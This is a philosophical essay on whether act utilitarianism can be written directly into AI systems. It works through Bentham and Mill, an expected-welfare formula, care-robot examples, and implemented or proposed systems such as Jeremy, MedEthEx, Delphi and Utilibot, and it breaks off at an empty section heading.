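# Utilitarianism as a Directly Programmable Rule for AI Systems

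## What the principle says and what it would mean to implement it

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone's happiness equally. The English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) gave the theory its classic form, and John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) wrote its best-known defence. Both describe morality in terms of amounts of happiness, which is why the theory comes up so often in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) ask whether a computer can run Bentham's and Mill's theory. The answer depends on what the theory requires and what "run" means.

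### The principle in Bentham and Mill

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) starts from the claim that pleasure and pain determine both what people do and what they ought to do. Under his "principle of utility", an action is approved or disapproved of according to its apparent tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of those whose interests are at stake. He applies this to acts of government as well as private conduct. He calls a community a "fictitious body" whose interest is only "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". This makes arithmetic possible, because there is no common good to count beyond the members' interests. In a note to the 1823 edition, Bentham preferred the name "greatest happiness principle" because the word "utility" did not clearly suggest pleasure and pain or the importance of how many people are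 affected.

Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that acts are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness" and wrong as they tend to produce its reverse. He defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. He counts the happiness of everyone concerned, and says an agent must weigh his own against other people's as impartially as a benevolent bystander would.

Mill, unlike Bentham, argues that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know two pleasures well may rank one so far above the other that they would not give it up for any quantity of the lesser. Ordinary addition cannot represent this preference, because if each helping of the lesser pleasure adds 1 and the higher pleasure is worth some finite number N, then N + 1 helpings of the lesser outweigh it. A programmer would have to either side with Bentham or rank outcomes by the higher pleasures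 first and use the lower ones only to break ties.

### From a good tendency to the best act

Neither of these statements plainly tells anyone to choose the *best* available act. Bentham says an act conforms to the principle when its tendency to increase happiness is greater than its tendency to reduce it. *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism* (Gustafsson, 2018) shows that this test, read literally, can approve the worse of two options or rule out both. Suppose an act brings 2 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, while leaving it undone brings 3 of pleasure and no pain. The act passes because its balance is positive, although leaving it undone would have been better by 2 units. Or suppose an act brings 1 unit of pain and leaving it undone brings 2, as with an unpleasant medicine. Both choices have a negative balance, so the agent cannot avoid doing wrong.

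Gustafsson argues that Bentham meant a more sensible test, in which we compare doing the act with not doing it and count an averted pain as a pleasure and a lost pleasure as a pain. An agent who avoids wrongdoing by that standard follows the best course of action open to them.

The usual modern version explicitly compares an act with every alternative. Gustafsson takes it from G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912), where an act is right exactly when nothing else the agent could have done would have caused more pleasure. Philosophers now tend to state it in terms of welfare, meaning how well a being's life goes for it, whether that consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else. Act utilitarianism is then the view that an act is right if no available alternative would produce more total welfare. The change from "positive balance" to "no better alternative" makes a large difference to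 a programmer, because a program that could have evaluated each act on its own must now compare it with all the other options.

### Why "the greatest number" had to go

The utilitarian slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is a poor specification. For example, a council might have three options that affect five neighbours.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | How many gain | Total |
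|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | +2 | +2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +5 | 2 | +10 |

Plan A benefits the greatest number of people, but it produces less total happiness than leaving everyone alone. Plan B produces the most happiness. A program told to maximise both cannot choose between the plans until someone sets a rate for trading total happiness against the number of people who benefit, and the slogan gives no such rate.

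Bentham eventually saw this himself. In *Happiness and Utility*, Burns traces the phrase from 1776, when Bentham called it a "fundamental axiom", to 1829, when he dropped "of the greatest number". Bentham argued, as the table illustrates, that counting only the majority's feelings can reduce a community's total happiness, most obviously when the minority is nearly as large as the majority. He was thinking of Catholics in Great Britain and Protestants in Ireland, who could be enslaved by their neighbours under the slogan. Act utilitarianism maximises total happiness regardless of how many people benefit, so it selects Plan B.

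### The rule as a formula

With that settled, the rule fits on one line. From the set A of available acts, choose the act a that has the largest value of

Σᵢ Σₒ P(o | a) × uᵢ(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, described in every respect that affects anyone's welfare. P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does act a, and for each act these probabilities add up to 1. The letter i stands for each being the act might affect, and uᵢ(o) is the welfare of being i in outcome o. Σ means "add up". Multiplying the total welfare in each outcome by the outcome's probability and adding the results gives the act's expected total welfare, and the rule selects the act for which this is highest.

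In the formula above, uᵢ has to measure welfare. A utility function in decision theory also assigns each outcome a number, but that number represents an agent's preferences and need not measure how well anyone's life goes. A program can therefore maximise a utility function of that kind without being utilitarian.

The formula also differs from Moore's definition, which concerns what an act *would* cause. It uses forecasts because they are all a machine has when it chooses. A well-judged act can therefore turn out badly, and utilitarians disagree about whether such an act is right.

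Bentham's own procedure is similar. As Gustafsson describes it, one takes a single person, adds up the pleasures an act seems likely to bring, both at first and later, subtracts the pains, repeats this for everyone affected and adds up the results. Gustafsson reconstructs the value of one pleasure as intensity × duration × probability × e^(−rt), where t is the number of years until it arrives and r is a discount rate. Bentham never fixed r, though he used 5% as an illustration. At that rate, a pleasure twenty years away counts for about 37% as much as the same pleasure today. The formula above has no such discount, so anyone who wants one must add it.

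### Five inputs

Suppose a care robot in a flat detects what may be smoke at night, and there is a 1% chance of a real fire. The robot can wake the two residents, Ana and Ben, or do nothing. Undisturbed sleep counts as 0. A broken night counts as −2 for Ana and −1 for Ben, and smoke injury counts as −400 for Ana and −500 for Ben. If waking them always gets them out unharmed, waking them scores −2 − 1 = −3, and doing nothing scores 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−900) = −9. Under the formula, the robot wakes them because that option has the higher score.

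Somebody had to provide everything in that calculation except the multiplication and addition. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper for a 1991 workshop, Gips lists four things a robot would need in order to reason from consequences: a way to describe the present situation, generate possible acts, predict the result of each, and evaluate that result. Describing the situation is part of predicting, since a prediction needs a starting point, and evaluating consists of three tasks. That makes five inputs, and changing any one of them can change what the robot does in the smoke case.

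1. The options. Let the robot look in the kitchen first, and suppose the look costs no safety. It now wakes the residents only if there is a fire, for a score of 0.01 × (−3) = −0.03. The comparison between waking and doing nothing was a comparison between two inferior choices.
2. The forecasts. With only the original two options, the verdict turns on whether the chance of fire is above or below 1 in 300. At 1 in 500, doing nothing scores −1.8 and wins.
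3. The beings who count. Put seven neighbours behind a thin wall, in no danger from the fire but each losing 1 unit if the robot sounds its alarm. Waking falls to −10, and doing nothing wins at −9. Gips runs through harder cases: people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales, robots.
4. A welfare number for each being in each outcome. Make the injuries a tenth as bad and the robot lets Ana and Ben sleep. Gips calls this "a tremendous problem of measurement", since the numbers must be comparable between people before anyone can add them. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers and concluded that every ethical principle needs some definition of welfare before a programmer can use it. Utilitarian principles need actual quantities as well.
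5. A way of adding. Gips writes the general form as a weighted sum, with one weight per person. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, and a designer worried about justice might give extra weight to the badly off. Utilitarianism makes all the weights equal, which is why none appear in the formula. If each of the seven neighbours counted for half, waking would score −6.5 and win again, but the robot would no longer be following the utilitarian rule.

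### Top-down and bottom-up design

Writing such a formula into a machine is a top-down approach, in which the designer starts from a stated principle and works out from it what the machine should do in each case. Wallach (2007) names two main families of top-down theory, utilitarianism and systems of duties or rules, such as the Ten Commandments and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

Engineers have built a simple rule-based machine. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes an "Ethical Layer", added to a robot's existing controller, that predicts the outcomes of the robot's possible actions and checks them against rules fixed in advance. The rules came from Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. In four experiments, a second humanoid robot stood in for the human, and the Ethical Layer enabled the first robot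 to keep it from harm. The same design would implement utilitarianism if it added up everyone's welfare in each predicted outcome instead of checking the outcome against rules.

In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral behaviour from examples, feedback or experience, without being given a principle in advance. One could collect ten thousand descriptions of night-time alarms, ask experienced nurses what they would do in each, and train a program to predict their answers. If the program behaves like a utilitarian, it does so because the nurses' answers were utilitarian, since nobody has told it to count happiness. Allen and colleagues compare such training to the way children acquire morals, which they note is not a very reliable process.

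The two approaches are easy to combine. A robot that runs the utilitarian formula might learn its fire forecasts from thousands of past alarms. Woodgate and Ajmeri call designs that combine a given rule with observation "hybrid". They found no work that used an ethical principle in a purely bottom-up way, which is roughly what one would expect, since a purely bottom-up system starts without a principle to apply.

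### Three meanings of "implementable"

Allen, Smit and Wallach observe in *Artificial Morality* that different design strategies call for different criteria of success. The designers of the nurse-trained program could check its answers against the nurses'. For a utilitarian machine, success can mean at least three things, so a claim that the rule is "directly implementable" may be true in one sense and false in another. The following chapters use all three as tests.

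The coding test is whether someone can write a program that returns the act with the largest sum when people supply the five inputs. For the smoke alarm, that program takes a dozen lines.

A machine passes the input test if it can obtain the five inputs for itself in situations its designers did not foresee. The care robot instead received the 1%, the −400 and a list of two residents from outside. Wallach suggests that to manage alone, a machine would need knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of its own actions, as well as some ability to tell whether its initial information is good enough to act on.

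The conduct test is whether the running machine does what the theory requires. A machine can pass the other two tests and still fail this one. If a robot with perfect inputs spends ten minutes summing over every possible outcome, it leaves Ana and Ben in the smoke, when by the theory's own standard it should have stopped calculating and woken them. Allen and colleagues suspect that the problem is general, because the consequences of any act continue more or less without limit. They also see a difficulty for moral philosophy, since if nobody can make a theory run as a program, it is unclear how the theory was supposed to guide people.

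Mill answered the objection that people have no time to calculate the effects of their actions. He argued that they need not work out the effects of murder and theft each time, because humanity has spent its whole history learning them. If he is right, an agent can do what the theory requires without doing the calculation. The nurse-trained program might then pass the conduct test on a night when the robot running the formula fails it, even though the program contains no welfare numbers.

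## Why the rule looks easy to program

Mill defended utilitarianism by arguing that people can be good utilitarians without doing the calculations. Much of the case for programming utilitarianism into machines rests instead on the idea that a machine can do the calculations and that the theory requires little else. People have given at least six reasons for this view. Most of them show that the rule would pass the coding test, but are much less relevant to the input and conduct tests.

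### One principle, so no conflicts

Giving a machine a single principle avoids conflicts between rules. A machine with several rules can meet a case where it cannot obey them all. For example, a care robot programmed never to lie and never to cause distress has no acceptable answer when a frail resident asks whether her sister has died. *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* (Della Foresta, 2020) treats this as the fault that disqualifies systems built on duties. Such a machine might raise an error and stop, which is tolerable when a supervisor is nearby but dangerous when nobody is, or it might continue towards its goal as if there were no conflict.

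Della Foresta's example has two self-driving cars side by side on a motorway, in radio contact. Car A carries five people and car B carries one. A third, human-driven car swerves towards A. If A brakes, accelerates or holds its course, at least five people come to harm. If B drives off the road, A can move into the gap, and the only foreseeable harm is to B's one passenger. Both cars run the same consequentialist program, so B leaves the road. On this view there is "always an unambiguous right action", and a machine can compute it.

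The answer is unambiguous because the example counts only people. Suppose it measured welfare instead, and the five would get whiplash, a loss of 10 each, while B's passenger would die, a loss of 1,000. Now B should stay where it is, since −50 is better than −1,000. The principle still gives one verdict, but somebody first had to decide how bad whiplash is compared with death. Similarly, the robot that must choose between a lie and a distressing truth no longer has two conflicting rules, but it needs an estimate of how much the lie would reduce welfare.

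A designer can also prevent some deadlocks by ranking the rules, as Asimov did, but his first law can still conflict with itself when the only way to save one human is to injure another. So the single principle does have an advantage here. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) grant that utilitarianism is consistent but reject it because they think every theory with one absolute principle overlooks conflicts between people's obligations. They see the lack of conflict as a sign that the theory has left something out. Their example is that the utilitarian rule permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

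### A ranking of any set of options

Anderson and colleagues also want a moral theory to be complete, meaning that it should determine how to act in any dilemma. Utilitarianism is complete because it gives every option a numerical score, and numbers can always be ranked. If two options tie for the highest score, either will do. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* says the whole procedure "may seem simple at first".

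The guarantee covers only options that have a single score. Suppose the smoke sensor's maker says only that the chance of a real fire is between 0.2% and 0.5%. Waking Ana and Ben still scores −3, but doing nothing now scores anywhere from −1.8 to −4.5, so the robot cannot tell which is better. To rank them, it has to pick one probability from the range, and the utilitarian principle does not determine which.

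Other rules can also rank options, some with less information. Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls used in his theory of justice, prefers the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, so it would be the better choice if ease of programming were the only consideration. In the smoke case, the worst outcome of waking the residents is −3 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −900, so a maximin robot would wake them even if the chance of fire were one in a million. The economist John Harsanyi objected that people who lived by this rule would never go outside. At a one-in-a-million chance of fire, the utilitarian robot scores doing nothing at −0.0009 and lets everyone sleep, which is surely right.

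### Exact and impartial arithmetic

Anderson and colleagues wrote a program, Jeremy, that adds up pleasures and displeasures as Bentham proposed. They concluded that machines could follow the theory at least as well as people and perhaps better. An ideal version would do the arithmetic strictly where a person would estimate, favour no one, and consider every possible action. Della Foresta goes further and says that machines compute utility more reliably than humans ever could.

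The claim in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* has a condition, however: "given the same data that human beings would need". People seldom go wrong in arithmetic such as adding −2 and −1. Their mistakes are usually in estimates such as the 1% and the −400. If the true chance of fire is 1 in 400 but the robot uses 1 in 200, its arithmetic will be right, but it will get −4.5 for doing nothing instead of −2.25, and it will wake two people it should have left alone.

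Impartiality has a similar limit. The formula gives everyone the same weight, and the machine will add the numbers without bias, but the numbers themselves can still favour someone. A person's weight only multiplies that person's welfare numbers, so doubling Ana's weight has the same effect as doubling all her numbers. A programmer who wanted to favour her could leave the weights equal and enter −4 for her broken night and −800 for her injury, and the formula would still look impartial to an inspector. The same bias could arise by accident if the robot measured distress by complaints and Ana complained more than Ben.

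### The resemblance to expected utility

Stenseke (2025) points out in *How to build nice robots* that some moral theories suit some programming methods better than others. Duties suit logic. Theories about outcomes suit planning algorithms, which search for a course of action that leads to a good result, and Bayesian networks, which calculate how likely various effects are given their causes. They also suit reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Della Foresta expects any future general AI to be a maximiser of some kind, and counts this in favour of a maximising ethics.

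The likeness is easy to see in the formulas. In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the largest value of

Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

where U(o) is the utility of outcome o. A reinforcement learner looks for the way of behaving that has the largest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If U(o) is the sum of everyone's welfare in outcome o, the first expression is the utilitarian formula. If each reward is the total welfare enjoyed during that step and γ is 1, the second expression applies the same idea to a sequence of acts. Engineers have spent decades writing software that maximises quantities like these, and it is tempting to conclude that they have already done most of the work of building a utilitarian machine.

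Planning algorithms that maximise expected utility can serve almost any goal, because the utility function U only has to record preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a function U such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected U. The conditions do not mention anyone's welfare, so a miser who cares only about coins can meet them. A robot whose utility is minus the number of alarms it sounds each year could maximise expected utility perfectly while leaving people in a smoke-filled building. The moral content of utilitarianism is the requirement that U measure everyone's welfare, and no planning algorithm supplies that requirement.

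A designer also can't get welfare numbers by copying each resident's utility function, because such a function has no natural zero or unit. Suppose the robot has to wake either Ana or Ben to check the kitchen. A broken night lowers Ana's utility by 2 and Ben's by 1, so the robot wakes Ben. If the designer multiplies all of Ben's numbers by 3, every choice he would make for himself stays the same, including every gamble, so the new numbers represent his preferences exactly as well as the old ones did. But his broken night now counts as a loss of 3, so the robot wakes Ana. If the numbers measured welfare, tripling them would mean claiming that Ben had three times as much at stake, which could be false.

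Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) find a related double meaning in the word "values", which can refer to people's preferences or to reasonably defensible ethical principles. They stress that we learn about the two in different ways. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from people's behavior what reward they seem to be pursuing. If Ben smokes in bed every night, the program will infer that he likes to. His behavior will not show whether smoking in bed makes his life better, or whether his liking for it should count against Ana's safety.

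The standard software can also discount later welfare, which the utilitarian formula does not do, even if no one chose the discount on moral grounds. Engineers often set the discount factor γ slightly below 1, partly to keep the sum finite. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a minute, an injury two hours away counts about 30% as much as the same injury now.

### Two centuries of scrutiny

Philosophers have been looking for faults in utilitarianism since Bentham published it, so its worst cases are already on record. This is an advantage over a rule that an engineer has just made up. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* reports objections to how the theory treats the creation of new people, to how it distributes welfare, and to adding one person's welfare to another's at all. Another well-known case is pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people.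 A designer could check a machine's behaviour in all of these cases before putting it into use.

Anderson and colleagues ask that a good theory agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They report that utilitarianism fails this test because most ethicists think it can allow violations of individual rights. Its defenders also disagree about what it requires. Some count pleasure and others count satisfied preferences. Harsanyi wanted to maximise average welfare instead of the total, and Michael Slote suggested that an act's consequences need only be good enough.

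In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) take this disagreement as a reason to avoid expert theories altogether. They argue that society has reached no consensus on general moral principles, so scientists who program one into a machine impose their own choice on everyone else, which is "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone". They prefer machines to learn from examples supplied by "people at large" rather than from rules supplied by "moral authorities". They trained their language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million moral judgements from paid online workers. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its answers matched the workers' on 92.8% of examples that were not in its training data.

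Their second argument was that AI "at least in its current form" could not follow abstract directives, which has become much less convincing. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) say only that applying abstract rules to complex situations is challenging for AI. They also make their point about consensus more modestly, saying that learning from examples lets researchers reduce the role of their own values, although complete neutrality may be impossible.

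The modest version is easier to defend, but it leaves a good deal of authority with the researchers. The workers were mainly educated, white and American, and somebody chose the datasets. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the original Delphi paper, objects that even a representative collection of judgements can only describe what people think. A description can include conflicting opinions, but a machine that has to act must settle on one. Jiang and colleagues say they intend only to describe, and the reply answers that their own list of stages for a machine ethics system ends with "Judge". Jiang and colleagues also accept that a model trained on the crowd will pick up its prejudices, and they want to correct these with top-down principles, which somebody will also have to choose.

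A top-down designer can answer the argument from disagreement without waiting for the experts to agree. The objection that nobody knows which moral theory is true applies equally to people, who act every day on moral beliefs they cannot prove. Whether anyone can find principles that everyone accepts depends on the setting. Utilitarians, Kantians and the neighbours would all want the robot to wake Ana and Ben when the flat is on fire. This is a good defence of top-down design in general, but it supports utilitarianism less, because these people agree on what the robot should do. Most of them have never accepted the utilitarian formula, and their agreement would support any rule that produced the same result.

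### Predictable and open to inspection

If designers write down a principle and the machine follows it, people should be able to predict what the machine will do and check afterwards how it reached its decision. Learned systems are hard to predict and hard to check. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* describes them as opaque and warns that there is no guarantee they will respect an important principle, even where it plainly applies.

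The case for inspection is the stronger of the two. The morning after an alarm, Ben can open the robot's log, see −3 against −9, and dispute the 1%. The program trained on nurses' answers would give him nothing comparable to dispute. But Ben can follow only the explicit part of the reasoning. If the 1% came from a neural network trained on old alarms, he can see the number but not the reason for it. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* proposes this same division, using explicit moral rules to make the decision and machine learning to estimate the quantities the rules need. It claims only to reduce the opacity to a justifiable level.

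The general effect of a utilitarian machine's actions would be easier to predict than the actions themselves. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its programmers could not have said what its next move would be, only that its moves would tend towards winning positions. Similarly, the owners of a utilitarian machine could expect it to raise total welfare, but they might not know whether it would sound an alarm, unlock the front door for a neighbour or do something that had never occurred to them. With a rule such as "sound the alarm whenever the sensor detects smoke", they would know what the machine would do if it detected smoke.

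Even the looser kind of prediction assumes that the machine finds the best act. In practice it would have to use shortcuts. People who knew the principle could predict the machine's behavior nearly as well as before if the shortcuts almost always led to the best act, but they could predict rather little if the shortcuts worked half the time.

### What the "if" has to carry

Wallach and Allen write in *Moral Machines* (2009) that if someone could state ethical principles or rules explicitly, "acting ethically would just be a matter of following the rules". The machine would only have to compute whether the rules allow what it is about to do. Utilitarianism appears to meet this condition already, since its principle can be stated in one sentence.

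The rule is explicit enough for a reader, but a program also needs every term to stand for something it can look up or measure. A program can apply "Do not exceed 30 miles an hour" because a speedometer supplies the speed, but it can't apply "Choose the act with the greatest expected welfare" until something supplies the welfare. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* calls this the in-practice problem of codifying ethics, meaning that morality may well consist of principles but people may still be unable to turn them into working algorithms. For utilitarianism, the paper traces the difficulty to two of the five inputs, the forecasts and the welfare numbers.

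There may also be a problem in principle. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that moral judgement does not depend on principles, because no general principle can capture all the ways in which morally relevant facts affect one another. If Dancy is right, no moral theory can supply a correct general rule to program. A utilitarian would reply that only welfare ultimately matters, and that amounts of it always combine by addition. People who find this plausible will think only the practical problem remains.

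Another objection, drawing on the philosopher Julia Annas, is that top-down design treats ethics like a technical manual. Someone can get a printer working by following the manual line by line, without understanding printers. Deciding which of several patients to treat first seems to take more than that, and an experienced doctor has something that a newcomer with a list of instructions lacks. The objection applies easily to utilitarianism because it consists of a single instruction.

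How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. Following instructions will not be enough if the machine is meant to be morally wise or to act for the right reasons. A manual may be enough if the machine only has to give right answers reliably in cases where nobody seriously disputes them, and a manual is then preferable because it is predictable and can be inspected. People could still make decisions like the doctor's themselves.

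This restriction gives top-down design its most defensible form, but it greatly weakens the case for choosing utilitarianism. The theory's main advantages were that it settles every conflict and ranks any set of options, and these matter most in the cases that the restriction excludes. In a flat with a smoke detector, for example, an ordinary fire-safety rule is enough.

### Are duties easier to code?

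Many people in the field think duties, not utilities, are the natural thing to program. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* calls them "computationally more tractable". A program can often check a duty by looking at a single act, while a maximiser has to compare that act with all the others. To follow the rule "Never open the medicine cabinet for anyone except the nurse", a program has to recognise the nurse, but it doesn't need forecasts or welfare numbers.

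Designers have often built rule-based systems. A 2020 survey of 50 implemented systems found duty-based elements in 22. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), which covers representative work rather than every paper, lists 20 papers under explicit rules and seven under act utilitarianism, with two in both groups. What researchers chose to build is weak evidence of what was easy. Several of the rule-based projects took their rules from existing codes, such as traffic law, the rules of the air and the laws of war, so part of the appeal may be that the rules were already written.

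Duties are much less simple when they mention harm or conflict with each other. The robot with the Ethical Layer followed rules, but it had to predict outcomes to know whether a human would come to harm. Anderson and colleagues had so much trouble with conflicts between duties that they turned to machine learning. When a patient refuses treatment, their program MedEthEx advises the health worker whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores both options from −2 to +2, in whole numbers, on three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy). Fixed weights could not express how the duties relate to one another, so the program learned a rule from ethicists' verdicts on four of the 18 possible cases, and that rule covered the other 14.

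MedEthEx needs a complex method to handle just three duties and two options. Stenseke finds that nearly all the decision problems posed by either kind of theory take too long to solve exactly in general. MedEthEx avoids most of that difficulty by limiting itself to a small problem and having the health worker answer questions about the case. Jeremy also relies on its user to enter the options, the people affected and an estimate of how much each of them will enjoy the result.

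## Programs that do the moral arithmetic

Jeremy translates Bentham's arithmetic almost directly into software. Other designers have tried to get some of the numbers from sensors or simulations instead of typed input. One designed a home-care robot that was never built, and a group in Bristol built a small wheeled robot that could predict the results of its own moves.

### Jeremy

Jeremy's user types in a description of an act and the name of a person it affects, then rates how much that person will enjoy the result and how likely the result is. The ratings for enjoyment are "very pleasurable" (2), "somewhat pleasurable" (1), "not pleasurable or displeasurable" (0), "somewhat displeasurable" (−1) and "very displeasurable" (−2). The ratings for likelihood are "very likely" (0.8), "somewhat likely" (0.5) and "not very likely" (0.2). Once the user has done this for each person and each act,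 Jeremy multiplies each person's two numbers, adds up the products for each act, and displays the act with the highest total, or all the top acts if there is a tie. Anderson and colleagues call the theory behind the program hedonistic act utilitarianism, which is act utilitarianism with pleasure as the only kind of welfare.

Suppose Ruth is planning an evening for her friends Cara and Dev. A concert is very likely to be very pleasurable for Cara but somewhat likely to be somewhat displeasurable for Dev. A walk by the river is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for Cara and somewhat likely to be somewhat pleasurable for Dev.

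| Act | Cara | Dev | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: concert | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| B: walk | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.3 |

Jeremy recommends the walk. If the program counted "very pleasurable" as 3 instead of 2, the concert's score would rise to 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 and it would win easily, although Ruth's answers and her friends' tastes would be the same. Any code above 2.25 would make the concert win. Changing a likelihood code can also reverse the result. If "very pleasurable" still counted as 2 but "somewhat likely" counted as 0.35, which is an ordinary way to use the phrase, the concert would win by 1.25 to 1.15.

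The labels only put pleasures in order. Ruth knows that "very pleasurable" is better than "somewhat pleasurable", but a sum also depends on how much better, and she never gave Jeremy that information. The programmers supplied it when they chose 2 and 1. Their choice means that one person's wonderful evening counts exactly as much as two people's pleasant ones, other things being equal. Doubling all five pleasure codes would not change the answer, because it would double every total, but changing their relative sizes can.

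Some answers do not depend on the exact codes. If Dev would like the concert just as much as the walk, and just as probably, then the concert is equally good for him and better for Cara, so it wins under any codes that keep the labels in order. But Ruth could work that out without a program. Jeremy could be modified to try a range of codes and warn the user whenever the winner changes, as it does in the original example.

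Five labels also can't capture how widely outcomes vary in how good or bad they are. In the smoke alarm case, a user would have to enter a serious injury as "very displeasurable" and a 1% chance as "not very likely". Doing nothing would then score 2 × (−2 × 0.2) = −0.8. A broken night is "somewhat displeasurable" and "very likely" for both residents, so waking them would score 2 × (−1 × 0.8) = −1.6. Jeremy would therefore choose to let Ana and Ben sleep, whereas the robot using the original numbers would wake them. The labels make the fire 20 times as likely as it is, but they also make Ana's injury only twice as bad as her broken night, instead of 200 times as bad as in the original figures.

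Bentham wanted to count how long a pleasure lasts, but Jeremy's form has no field for duration. A user could enter both a minute's embarrassment and a year of back pain as "somewhat displeasurable". The form also takes only one estimate per person for each act, so it can't represent an operation that will probably cure the patient but might kill her.

Anderson and colleagues describe the input requirements as simplified, and a programmer could easily add a finer scale and a box for duration. These changes would fix the smoke case only if the user knew to enter −400. Their reason for relying on the user is sensible. AI programs in general have trouble getting the data they need, and people can supply it to a program that only gives advice. But this means Jeremy doesn't attempt the input test, and it can't recommend dinner if Ruth never thinks of it.

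Nobody seems to have checked whether people make better decisions with Jeremy than without it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) lists no evaluation of the program, and its makers soon moved on to MedEthEx.

### Utilibot

A care robot can't fill in a form, so it would need another source of numbers for its moral arithmetic. Cloos (2005) proposed in *The Utilibot Project* to read them from the user's body. Utilibot 1.0 would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter for one person. It would also watch that person for signs of a heart attack, a stroke or an irregular heartbeat. In an emergency it would call for help, give aspirin and oxygen, and send the user's vital signs to the dispatcher or hospital.

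Cloos used vital signs as a proxy for well-being. The user would wear a monitor that transmits heart activity, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. Utilibot would convert the readings to a scale from −1000 (death) to +1000 (perfect vital signs). For example, a body temperature of 108°F (42°C) or more would score −1000, and 104°F (40°C) might score −800.

Cloos argues that the scale isn't arbitrary, because biology determines the best blood pressure for a human being. Biology may determine the top of the scale, and death the bottom, but someone still has to choose the values in between. For example, a straight line from a normal 98.6°F to 108°F would put the 104°F fever at about −150 instead of −800.

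The choice matters when the robot has to weigh a risk. Suppose a drug will either kill the patient, with probability p, or restore her to perfect health. Its expected utility is 1000(1 − p) − 1000p, or 1000 − 2000p. If the fever scores −800, giving the drug beats leaving her alone whenever p is below 0.9. If the fever scores −150, the limit is 0.575. So on either version of the scale, the robot should give a feverish patient a drug with a 50% chance of killing her, which is absurd. A planner that accounted for the fact that most fevers pass would be less reckless, but its scale would still put a high fever more than halfway from perfect health to death.

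Cloos put more of the design into forecasting and planning. The software, called Wellnet, has four parts.

- The User Network is a Bayesian network that estimates the state of the user's health from sensor readings, symptoms and risk factors. It could estimate the chance that someone with high blood pressure, numbness and a particular change in heart rhythm is having a stroke.
- The Environment Network does the same for hazards in the home, such as the chance of a fall when the kitchen floor is wet.
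- The Decision Network combines these estimates with the actions open to the robot and the utilities of the states that might follow.
- The Planner turns all this into a Markov decision process, which is a description of a task as a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them under each action, and a reward for each state.

The Planner solves the Markov decision process by policy iteration. It starts with a plan that gives an action for every state the robot might enter, and works out how well the plan does in the long run from each state. It then changes the action wherever a different one would do better, and repeats this until no change helps. This lets the robot handle decisions whose results depend on later events. For example, mopping is safe if nobody crosses the floor before it dries, so Utilibot would check the user's calendar and habits before starting, or ask whether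 she'll be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

The program would do much of the work that Jeremy leaves to its user. But it would start with probabilities from medical experts, case studies and published statistics, adjusted to the individual user through a health questionnaire. Designers would also set some rewards by hand, such as a penalty for spraying cleaning fluid on food. Mistakes at this stage would directly affect the robot's behaviour. Cloos has it give aspirin to a person having a stroke, for instance. Aspirin can help if a clot caused the stroke but can make things worse if the cause is bleeding in the brain, and the robot can't distinguish the two from vital signs alone.

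Utilibot 1.0 also doesn't add up welfare across people, since it considers only one person. The design gives the robot no reason to avoid leaving a puddle where only a visitor would slip. Caring for one person is a fine role for a home robot, but a utilitarian has to care about the visitor too. Cloos planned to replace vital signs with pleasure and pain in version 2.0 and to include a second person in version 3.0.

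Cloos did not build Utilibot. The paper "sketches a potential implementation", lists equipment including a robotic floor mop, an oxygen tank and a bar-code scanner, and suggests testing the robot in a laboratory fitted out as a smart home, but it reports no working program or trial. Twelve years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier efforts to equip real robots with moral principles, neither of which was Utilibot.

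### The robot that tried to save two others

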